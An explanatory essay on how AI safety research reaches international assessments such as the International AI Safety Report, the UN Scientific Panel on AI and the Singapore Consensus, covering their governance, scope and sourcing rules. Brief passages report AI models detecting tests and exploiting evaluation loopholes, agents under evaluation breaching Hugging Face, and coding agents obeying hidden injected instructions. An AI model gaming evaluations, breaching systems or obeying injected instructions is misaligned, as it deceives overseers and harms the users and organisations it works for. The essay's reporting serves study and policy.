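# How AI safety research gets into international scientific assessments

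## The reports and the people who write them

International scientific assessments of AI are reports in which researchers gather and weigh the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well the known safeguards work, so that governments can work from a shared account. They are a kind of synthesis report, which assesses existing research for decision-makers and contains no new experiments. Two bodies write them about AI for a worldwide readership. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. Their reports can bring findings from AI safety research (the study of how AI systems fail or help people do harm, and of how to prevent it) to officials who will never read the original papers.

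### Why governments commission them

Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, called frontier models, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its first report, quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. A common report puts negotiators on a more equal footing. Every member state receives the assessment at the same time, whatever its level of technological development, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

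Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a bargain between governments and scientists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, scientists need freedom from political influence to write credible ones, and an institution that mismanages the balance loses its authority.

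The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 members. The IPCC says its volunteer experts assess thousands of published papers a year and that it does no research of its own. At the end of the process, government delegates and lead authors edit and approve each Summary for Policymakers in week-long meetings, according to ECIU's *What is the IPCC?*. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, named the IPCC as the inspiration for an AI report. On paper, the two AI bodies adopted the IPCC's practice of assessing existing research but not its approval meeting, which is probably their biggest difference from it.

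AI adds a problem of timing, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence on their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They respond by stating what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking the gaps. The UN Panel uses the same phrase, but the passage that The Citizen quotes mentions only the risk of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision. This slightly different claim leans further towards early action.

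The dilemma also affects which kinds of publication the writers can use, and four terms recur throughout. In peer review, independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv repository, before peer review or without it, though the same paper may later appear in a journal. Grey literature consists of reports that companies, institutes, governments and charities publish outside journals and conferences. A system card is a developer's own document on the tests and safeguards of a model it releases.

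### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a report on the science of frontier AI. According to the UK government's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, but would produce no new material and make no policy recommendations. The statement lists the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report and promised him a secretariat.

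The UK government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in a press release. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, followed on 29 January 2025 with about 100 experts, and the team presented it at the Paris summit that February, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

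A yearly report soon looked too slow, so in October 2025 the team began issuing Key Updates, short reports between the annual editions. According to the foreword of the first update, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and its scope was narrower than that of the first.

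Five groups of people produce a report of this kind.

The Chair, still Bengio in 2026, leads the work and has ultimate responsibility for it.

The writing group drafts the text. For the 2026 Report it had 33 members besides the Chair: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others. Most work at universities, research institutes and policy organisations, and none lists a developer of frontier models as an affiliation. The Report does list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies among its reviewers.

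Senior advisers are established researchers who advise the writers and read a consolidated draft. There were 24 in 2026, including Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country or organisation nominates one person, often a scientist. Australia's member for the 2026 edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees comment on drafts and promote the findings at home, as the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* requires. The 2026 volume refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, break down into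 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The printed list omits the United States, which was at Bletchley, but includes New Zealand, which was not on the Bletchley list.

The secretariat organises the work. Its staff come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The UK has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for it.

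The formal rules give scientists the final say on content and give no government a veto. The fullest rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which gives the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. If members of the Expert Advisory Panel still disagree after meeting, the Chair decides, and dissenters may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures cover only the interim report and the first edition. The arrangement changed slightly for 2026. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback.

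The UK government says there was "no industry or government influence" on the content of the first edition. That is a strong claim from the government that commissioned the report and hosts its secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates the nominees' comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Governments can therefore try to persuade the writers through a process that UK government staff administer, but the rules don't let them hold the text back until the wording suits them.

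### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a firmer legal footing and a much broader remit. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year summarizing existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with thematic briefs where the Panel finds them necessary. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a yearly meeting of governments and other parties.

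The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. One Co-Chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. An open call in September and October 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Minkara (2026) gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as Co-Chairs.

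The United States objected to the UN Panel. Its representative said the Trump administration would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and she criticized the "nontransparent way" the members were chosen. Guterres says in the same Inquirer report that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. The United States is also absent from the 2026 Report's Expert Advisory Panel. Its position is awkward for both projects, which exist to give all governments the same facts.

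Guterres told the members that they had only a few months to settle their working methods, form working groups and deliver a substantive assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They published it as a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report groups its findings into seven domains, which cover the economy, education, human rights and child safety as well as the management of AI risks (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York in May, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

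The first thematic brief came sooner, on 21 September 2026. It covers how AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version.

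It is less clear who decides what the UN Panel publishes than it is for the International AI Safety Report. A secretariat under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, supports the members, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that outsiders could not tell whether states filter the Panel's output, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. They also found no account of how the members settle the content when they disagree. The preliminary report says only that "no member endorses every point".

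The Panel's own statement resolves the question about approval, at least formally. The complaint about disagreement is harder to dismiss, because the forty members have no published rule for disputes and readers cannot see how they settle them. Governments also have influence unrelated to wording, since the resolution allows the General Assembly to decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at a review during its eighty-second session, in 2027.

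Guterres keeps asking for more of this kind of work. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he spoke in favour of comparable assessments and common terminology across countries, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

### The Singapore Consensus

A third document, the Singapore Consensus, lists the research questions in AI safety that its contributors most want answered. It is not quite a synthesis report. It came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in April 2025, and a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to a new version that July. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report.

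The 2026 text sorts the priorities into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The contributors made the last a separate area in 2026 because they judged from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not enough. One priority is designing evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

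Employees of AI companies play a larger role here than in the International AI Safety Report. The more than 100 contributors here come from 13 countries and include academics, officials, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all taking part in an individual capacity.

Many people who worked on the 2026 Report also worked on the Consensus. Bengio sits on the steering committee with three of the Report's senior advisers. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, both in the Report's writing group, helped to write the Consensus, and Clare and two of the chapter leads contributed to it. A priority agreed in Singapore will not necessarily appear in the next Report, but a researcher can read the Consensus to learn which open questions some of the Report's writers consider urgent.

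| Body | Who commissions it | Who writes | How often | Do governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its 195 members | Volunteer expert authors | In cycles of several years | Yes, the Summary for Policymakers |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government, after the agreement at Bletchley | The Chair and a writing group of over 30 | Yearly since 2025, with two Key Updates in late 2025 | No; their nominees comment on drafts |
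| UN Panel | The UN General Assembly | Its 40 members | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between | No, according to the Panel |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as convener | A writing team, with over 100 contributors | After each meeting so far (2025 and 2026) | No approval step described; officials contribute as individuals |

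## Which research questions the reports take up

Writers work through a synthesis report section by section and cite papers that help them answer each section's question. A study on a subject without a section can at best be cited in passing, to support some other point. This follows from the reports' structure rather than from any published rule, but it means that some research has little chance of being cited before anyone has judged its quality. The International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel's report and the Singapore Consensus divide the field differently, and the Safety Report changed its divisions between the first full edition and the second.

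### What the second Safety Report left out

Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This excludes much machine-learning research, such as work on programs that only read X-rays.

The first edition from DSIT had four sections on malicious use: fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical attacks. Its sections on malfunctions covered reliability, bias and loss of control. Six more sections covered "systemic risks": labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

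For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the four sections on malicious use under slightly different titles. They dropped the section on bias from the malfunctions and cut the systemic risks to two sections, one on labour markets and a new one on human autonomy. Judging by the 2025 contents list, the sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright had filled about 29 pages, 11 of them on the environment. The 2026 contents list also has no section corresponding to the 2025 edition's six pages on technical methods for protecting privacy.

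A footnote in the 2026 Report acknowledges the change and names those four subjects as examples. Market concentration and the research gap between countries also lost their sections, but the footnote doesn't mention them. A subject without its own section can still appear briefly. The opening pages of the 2026 Report still state that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A paper on unequal access could support a sentence like that, but the report no longer has several pages on the subject where the writers would explain the paper's method and weigh it against other work.

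The report now covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio says the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, both because high uncertainty about these risks makes rigorous analysis especially valuable and because a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN Panel. The introductory pages also cite the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit and which stressed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. The declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it is consistent with the narrower scope but does not require it.

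The argument from uncertainty is strong for a subject like loss of control, where the worst outcomes have not happened and researchers must reason from partial evidence, but it is a weaker reason to leave out AI's environmental effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists AI's use of energy, water and minerals among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures and reports this use in a standard way across the life of a system.

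The argument from complementarity depended on the UN Panel, whose members' terms began nine days after the 2026 Report came out. The Panel's first report followed five months after the 2026 Report, and until then neither series had current coverage of the dropped subjects.

### What the UN Panel covers

The UN Panel sorts its findings into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
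- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Three of the four subjects that the Safety Report lists as dropped have a clear place here. The environment shares a domain with security, and the Panel plans a separate brief on it. Privacy comes under human rights, mostly in connection with surveillance. Bias appears in several places, as a failure of AI systems to match human values, as a cause of unlawful discrimination, and as a reason models serve some cultures badly.

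Copyright receives the least coverage. The Panel mentions it in a discussion of what attracts investors to build data centres, and again in a list of legal questions that may deserve deeper study. Research on how much protected text a model reproduces had an obvious section in 2025 but has none in either of the 2026 reports.

The Panel also covers AI built for a single task, which the Safety Report leaves out. One of its examples is a system that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Research on the reliability of such medical software therefore fits only in the UN report.

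The UN report covers a broad range of topics in little depth. Most technical safety work belongs in its domains on AI science, security and management, each of which runs to three or four pages, mostly of bullet points. The 2026 Safety Report, by comparison, gives seven pages to cyberattacks alone and eight to loss of control. The UN report has far less room for technical papers, though the findings it does include may be prominent. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents a technical safety claim, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, as the report's central warning.

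Because of the ban on military subjects, the Panel treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate insofar as it concerns the military domain. It does discuss what terrorists or other non-state actors might do with AI. A different assessment would have to take up a study of how AI could speed up a state's weapons programme.

### Where four kinds of technical work fit

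The Singapore Consensus has the tightest scope of the three documents. Bengio and colleagues limit it to technical research on making general-purpose AI trustworthy, excluding policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They also refer readers to the matching chapters of the Safety Report, using the 2025 edition's numbering. Chapter 3.3 is about identifying and assessing risks in that edition, but about technical safeguards in the 2026 edition.

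Four kinds of technical work show how much the choice of report matters. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model. Safeguard robustness research tests how well a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get around them. Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous things, and bias measurement checks whether it treats groups of people differently. The table's entries for the Safety Report follow its section titles, so they show where a paper would fit, not where the report already cites one.

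| Kind of work | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4.2, monitoring and intervention | 3.3, technical safeguards and monitoring | 2.1, as a response to weak tests; 3.1, AI science | 2.3.3, understanding system behaviour and cognition |
| Robustness of safeguards | 3.4.1, training more trustworthy models | 3.3; 3.4 for open-weight models | 3.4, security; 3.7, in a passage on open-source AI | 2.2.4, adversarial robustness; 2.2.5, open-weight models; 2.3.1, red-teaming |
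| Capability evaluation | 1.2, current capabilities; 3.3, risk identification and assessment | 1.2; 2.1.3 and 2.1.4 for cyber, biological and chemical risks; 3.2, risk management practices | 2.1, measurement; 3.1; 3.7 | 1.1, system evaluations |
| Bias measurement | 2.2.2, bias | No section | 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 | No heading; nearest are multilingual safety tests in 1.1 and disagreement over values in 2.1 |

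(Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and modify. In red-teaming, testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

Capability evaluation fits into more parts of the reports than any other research topic, because the same test result can serve as evidence of progress, as evidence of a particular risk or as an example of how companies manage risk. At least three of the seven developments that Bengio and colleagues list at the front of the 2026 Report rest on capability tests or concern the tests themselves. One is that companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

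The reports differ in how they assess interpretability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers it a promising way to address the problem that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. One method is to train a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to predict whether the model is being honest. The Panel notes that outsiders can check this on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic, writing that it is unclear how much unique practical value such techniques offer.

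The reports can also put the same topic in different categories. The Panel counts "chain of thought", the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers, as an interpretability method. The Singapore contributors discuss monitoring those steps under the category of control, alongside other ways of supervising a system in use. An author who looks only under "interpretability" may miss where a paper would fit best.

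All the reports cover work on safeguards, but they emphasise different results. The Singapore Consensus gives the most detail about methods. It describes a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on the protections of 19 commercial AI systems, and a study in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models protected after their initial training. The UN Panel focuses more on what happens when protection fails. It reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material that the agents read.

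Bias measurement lost the most from the narrowing. Its best remaining overlap with safety research is probably the study of differences between languages. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and the Singapore contributors call for safety benchmarks that cover many languages. Both groups would be interested in a study that finds unequal protection between languages, but a study that finds unequal treatment of job applicants would fit the UN report much better than the Singapore one.

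### The evidence gaps that the reports publish

The reports also list questions that nobody has answered well. In his foreword to the first full edition, published by DSIT, Bengio writes that the team restructured the text after the interim report, partly to highlight evidence gaps for policymakers. The 2026 Report describes the gaps in each section, alongside the risks they concern.

Some questions are about measuring known harms. Bengio and colleagues write that the harms from scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". Other questions concern technical safety. Models now more often distinguish between tests and real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information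 technology, also finds "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in risk management.

The UN Panel collects its gaps in one list near the end of its report. It gives seven examples:

- whether AI raises productivity across a whole economy
- what happens to jobs
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemical and biological technology
- AI's demands on the environment
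- the effects of its supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- what AI does to individuals and societies over time

In the list of gaps, only the item on chemical and biological misuse is close to technical safety research. The technical gaps are in the domain sections, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the verification of AI systems an open challenge and says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are underdeveloped. Officials who turn straight to the list would think that the uncertainty is mostly economic and social.

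The Singapore Consensus, which is written for people who fund and do research, describes the most specific gaps. Bengio and colleagues write that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously what an open-weight model might do after realistic tampering. They also report that the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker, a figure that engineers can try to improve on but that is of little use to officials.

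### Are the reports too technical?

Roel Dobbe raises a more basic objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that the International AI Safety Report's framing favours technical fixes over the study of whole systems in use. On this view, adding more papers on interpretability or robustness would not help much, because the report would still focus on technical fixes when safety depends on the whole system.

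The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes system safety as the study of how technical components interact with an organisation's processes and incentives. The approach has a long history in aircraft flight control and nuclear reactors. If a company discovers worrying behaviour in its model, the danger depends largely on whether its staff escalate the problem quickly or play it down because they have other priorities. A test of the model alone cannot show which they will do.

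There is good evidence that the setting matters. The UN Panel describes a randomised experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with AI help. During practice, students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students who used a tutoring version built around hints did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced that harm. A report that assessed only the model's ability at mathematics would have missed this effect on students' learning, which matters most to a school.

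Dobbe had fair grounds to criticize the first edition of the Safety Report. Its third chapter was called "Technical approaches to risk management", and only one section, five pages long, mentioned society in its title. In the 2026 edition, the chapter is now called "Risk management" and opens with eight pages on technical and institutional challenges. Another 15 pages cover risk management practices, and eight cover building societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Technical safeguards and open-weight models together take up 18 pages.

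Page counts suggest the objection is somewhat weaker now, but they can't settle it. A report can have sections on both institutions and safeguards without anyone studying how the two affect each other, which is what system safety is about. The second edition moved closer to Dobbe's position on how to manage risks, but its narrower scope moved it further from his position on which risks to examine. Bias and privacy can't be studied well without research on systems in use, because the harm from a biased or intrusive system depends heavily on who uses it and on whom.

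The acknowledgements of the 2026 Report list Dobbe among its informal reviewers, so the team was in contact with a critic, though that doesn't mean the Report answers his argument. A defender of the Report could say that a general-purpose model is used in far too many settings for any writing team to assess them all, whereas testing the model itself gives every government some information about the product it is getting. This is a reasonable defence of starting with the model, but it doesn't justify assessing only the model, and the other two bodies assess more than that.

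The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to adopting Dobbe's view when it says that evaluators must assess "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users, not the model alone". In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They make it a research priority to understand why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they already have. But they exclude policy research, and with it studies of the laws that might compel organisations to apply those safeguards.

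## Which kinds of source can be cited

The International AI Safety Report has always cited sources besides peer-reviewed work, including preprints, system cards, company announcements and newspaper stories. In the interim report and the first full edition, the writers explained how they identified good sources, but they do not do so in the introduction to the 2026 edition.

### Six criteria for a good source

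Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, states that not all of the sources are peer-reviewed, because the field moves so quickly. He commits the writers to citing only high-quality sources and gives six criteria for recognising one:

- It makes an original contribution and advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
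- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of them critically.
- It makes the limitations of those methods clear.
- It has influenced the scientific community.

A careful author can meet most of these criteria before anyone else has read the paper, but influence depends on other researchers. A well-written paper with a false result could satisfy all six. The list omits several things a statistician would ask about: whether anyone has repeated the experiment, whether the data and code are public, how large the sample was and who paid for the work.

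The 2026 Report cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a preprint by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. The July 2026 version of the Singapore Consensus also appears to describe this work, as an experiment on filtering biological hazards out of training data. The researchers trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The paper does well on originality. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, far more than models with existing protections. That comparison also ties the work to earlier research. An obvious objection is that an attacker could simply paste the missing information into a prompt. The researchers tried this and found that the filtered models could still use what they were given, so they answered the objection and stated a limitation in one go. They describe the filtering method and released the models, so outsiders can check the result. (Whether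 it holds for frontier models, which are far larger, is another matter.)

Influence is the hardest criterion for the preprint to meet. It appeared in August 2025, and the 2026 Report covers evidence published before December of that year, which left under four months for anyone to build on it. But Casper, one of the researchers, belongs to the Report's writing group, and Stella Biderman, the preprint's last-named author, is one of the Report's informal reviewers. The Report's writers therefore almost certainly knew of the paper, though this doesn't show that it was included because of those connections.

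If two unknown students had posted the same text on the same day, they would have met the criteria on literature, objections, methods and limitations just as well. But they could not have shown influence by December, and they would have found it harder to persuade anyone that they had advanced the field, because that judgement depends partly on what researchers in the field have noticed.

In practice, Bengio's team cannot have required sources to be influential. The interim report came out in May 2024 and cites *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a preprint that Anwar and colleagues had posted in April. A month is too short for a paper to influence a scientific community. Casper, who was already in the writing group, also co-wrote that paper. The stated criteria allow this, since Bengio writes that they "include" the six and doesn't say that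 a source must meet all of them.

Some of the interim report's other references make sense only if the criteria apply to research findings and not to plain facts. Bengio cites a *New York Times* story about the shortage of AI chips and a power company's press release about the sale of a data-centre site. Neither makes an original contribution to science or discusses objections to its claims. They support statements about events, for which a news story or press release may be the only public record.

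System cards fall in between. A model's release date is a plain fact, but a developer's claim that the model can't help a novice make a weapon is a scientific finding, and a reader would want to see the methods, the limitations and the strongest objections. A system card may describe the tests in detail, but developers have little reason to use it to survey the literature or argue with their critics.

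### What became of the criteria

The 2025 edition repeats the list almost word for word, along with the admission about peer review, but DSIT changed "criteria" to "indicators" when describing the six points. The new word better describes what the writers had been doing, since they were looking for signs of quality and "criteria" sounds like a set of conditions.

The introduction to the 2026 edition omits both the list and the sentence about peer review. Bengio and colleagues write only that they draw on a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence, but they add a short account of how the strength of the evidence varies between risks, which the earlier introductions lacked. They write that harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity now have robust empirical support, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises,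 controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

This is arguably more useful to an official than a promise about sources, because it shows which chapters are well supported, but it's less useful to a researcher who wants to know what the writers look for. It also gives readers less to check. In his foreword, Bengio calls the Report the most rigorous assessment available, and a published standard for sources would have helped outsiders test that claim. The team has probably not lowered its standards, since several of the same people wrote both editions, but no one outside the team can be sure.

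The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is even less specific. In the opening pages of its preliminary report, it promises "the best available evidence at the time of publication" and commits to revising it. It also promises balance, which it defines as evaluating empirical data without undue optimism or pessimism. The Panel does not explain how its members tell good evidence from bad, either in these pages or on its web page about the report.

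The Panel signals doubt through its wording. It cites "one study" for the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It writes that AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have" cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. A careful reader can tell that these claims are less well supported than others, but not whether the problem is the number of studies, their methods or the lack of peer review.

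### The asterisk for company research

The Safety Report labels one kind of source, research from for-profit AI companies, with an asterisk next to the reference number. The 2026 edition calls such a source an "industry-affiliated reference". The rule changed between the two full editions, as the notes above their reference lists show.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What a company publishes itself | Reports by a for-profit AI company get an asterisk | Papers by a for-profit AI company get an asterisk |
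| Works covered by the test of who the authors are | Preprints | Papers in general |
| Share of authors who must work for such companies | At least 50% | More than half |
| Stated basis | The affiliations that the publication lists | None given |
| Stated caveat | For information only, and not exhaustive | None given |

The threshold changed only slightly. A preprint by one company researcher and one professor would get an asterisk under the 2025 rule but not under the 2026 rule. Extending the rule from preprints to papers in general looks like a much bigger change, because the asterisk would also apply to everything that company staff publish in journals and at conferences.

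The 2026 reference list doesn't follow that broader rule. Bengio and colleagues cite the following four works without an asterisk:

- reference 26, on PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots, in the proceedings of a 2023 machine-learning conference
- reference 27, on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, in *Nature*
- reference 43, *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 conference paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models
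- reference 63, a 2022 conference paper on training language models to follow instructions with the help of human feedback

Researchers at Google and its sister companies wrote most or all of the first three, and OpenAI staff wrote most of the last. All four should have an asterisk under the printed definition.

The Report cites all of these papers from a journal or from conference proceedings. Under the 2025 rule, the authorship test applied only to preprints, so papers like these were exempt. The 2026 team seems to have kept this practice but printed a shorter definition that no longer describes it. Among the first 90 references in the 2026 list, asterisks appear only on preprints and on items that organisations published themselves, such as system cards and web pages.

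*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, a paper by Google researchers, showed how to use a transformer to recognise images. In the interim report, Bengio cites the conference version, without an asterisk. In the 2026 list, Bengio and colleagues cite the arXiv version, with an asterisk. The authors and their employer are the same in both cases, and only the version cited is different.

References 63 and 64 in the 2026 list are an even closer pair. Both are 2022 papers on improving a language model with human feedback, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's preprint has an asterisk but OpenAI's conference paper does not, so a reader who relied on the label would conclude that only Anthropic's paper came from a company.

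Other references have an asterisk they shouldn't have. The 2025 edition from DSIT marks a draft definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. Both full editions mark the paper about Octo, a robotics model, though most of its authors worked at universities. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when marking lists this long by hand. The 2025 edition has over 1,300 references, and the 2026 acknowledgements list only one person for quality control and formatting of citations.

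The asterisk is therefore a rough guide. It doesn't indicate a paper's quality, and its absence doesn't mean that a paper is independent of industry. Even a perfectly applied label would miss academic work that a company funded, or an outside evaluation that depended on a company's permission to test the model. Counting asterisks will probably underestimate the share of company research, because some company papers lack the label, including some of the most influential in the field.

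### How the IPCC handles the same problem

The IPCC's procedures for preparing reports include an annex on the use of literature. Authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations, but they then have an extra responsibility to make sure the source is sound. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. The rule excludes blogs, social networks, broadcast media, and results passed on only in conversation or by letter.

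A well-known error in the IPCC's 2007 assessment shows why the IPCC cares about which sources it cites. The assessment said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the conservation charity WWF that was not peer-reviewed. The IPCC had to disown the claim in January 2010. Later that year the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods. The IPCC already had a procedure for checking such sources when the mistake happened, but the review found that authors had not always followed it, and recommended clearer guidance on which kinds of source were unacceptable.

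System cards could qualify as industry reports under the IPCC's rule if the authors checked them. The newspaper story about chips that the interim report cites would be doubtful. So would the blog post on monitoring AI systems after their release that the 2026 Report cites from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

The rule would need changes to work for AI, though. It groups conference proceedings with company and government reports, but the leading machine learning conferences review papers before accepting them and publish much of the best work. A body that copied the rule literally would treat *Attention Is All You Need* as a source needing special care. The more useful part of the rule assigns responsibility for checking sources. The six criteria describe a good source but don't require anyone to confirm that a particular preprint meets them.

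### Should the writers use preprints and system cards?

The usual argument for citing preprints is that they appear sooner than journal papers. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a paper that spends a year in peer review describes systems that few people still use, so a report that cited only journals would give governments well-checked facts about outdated models.

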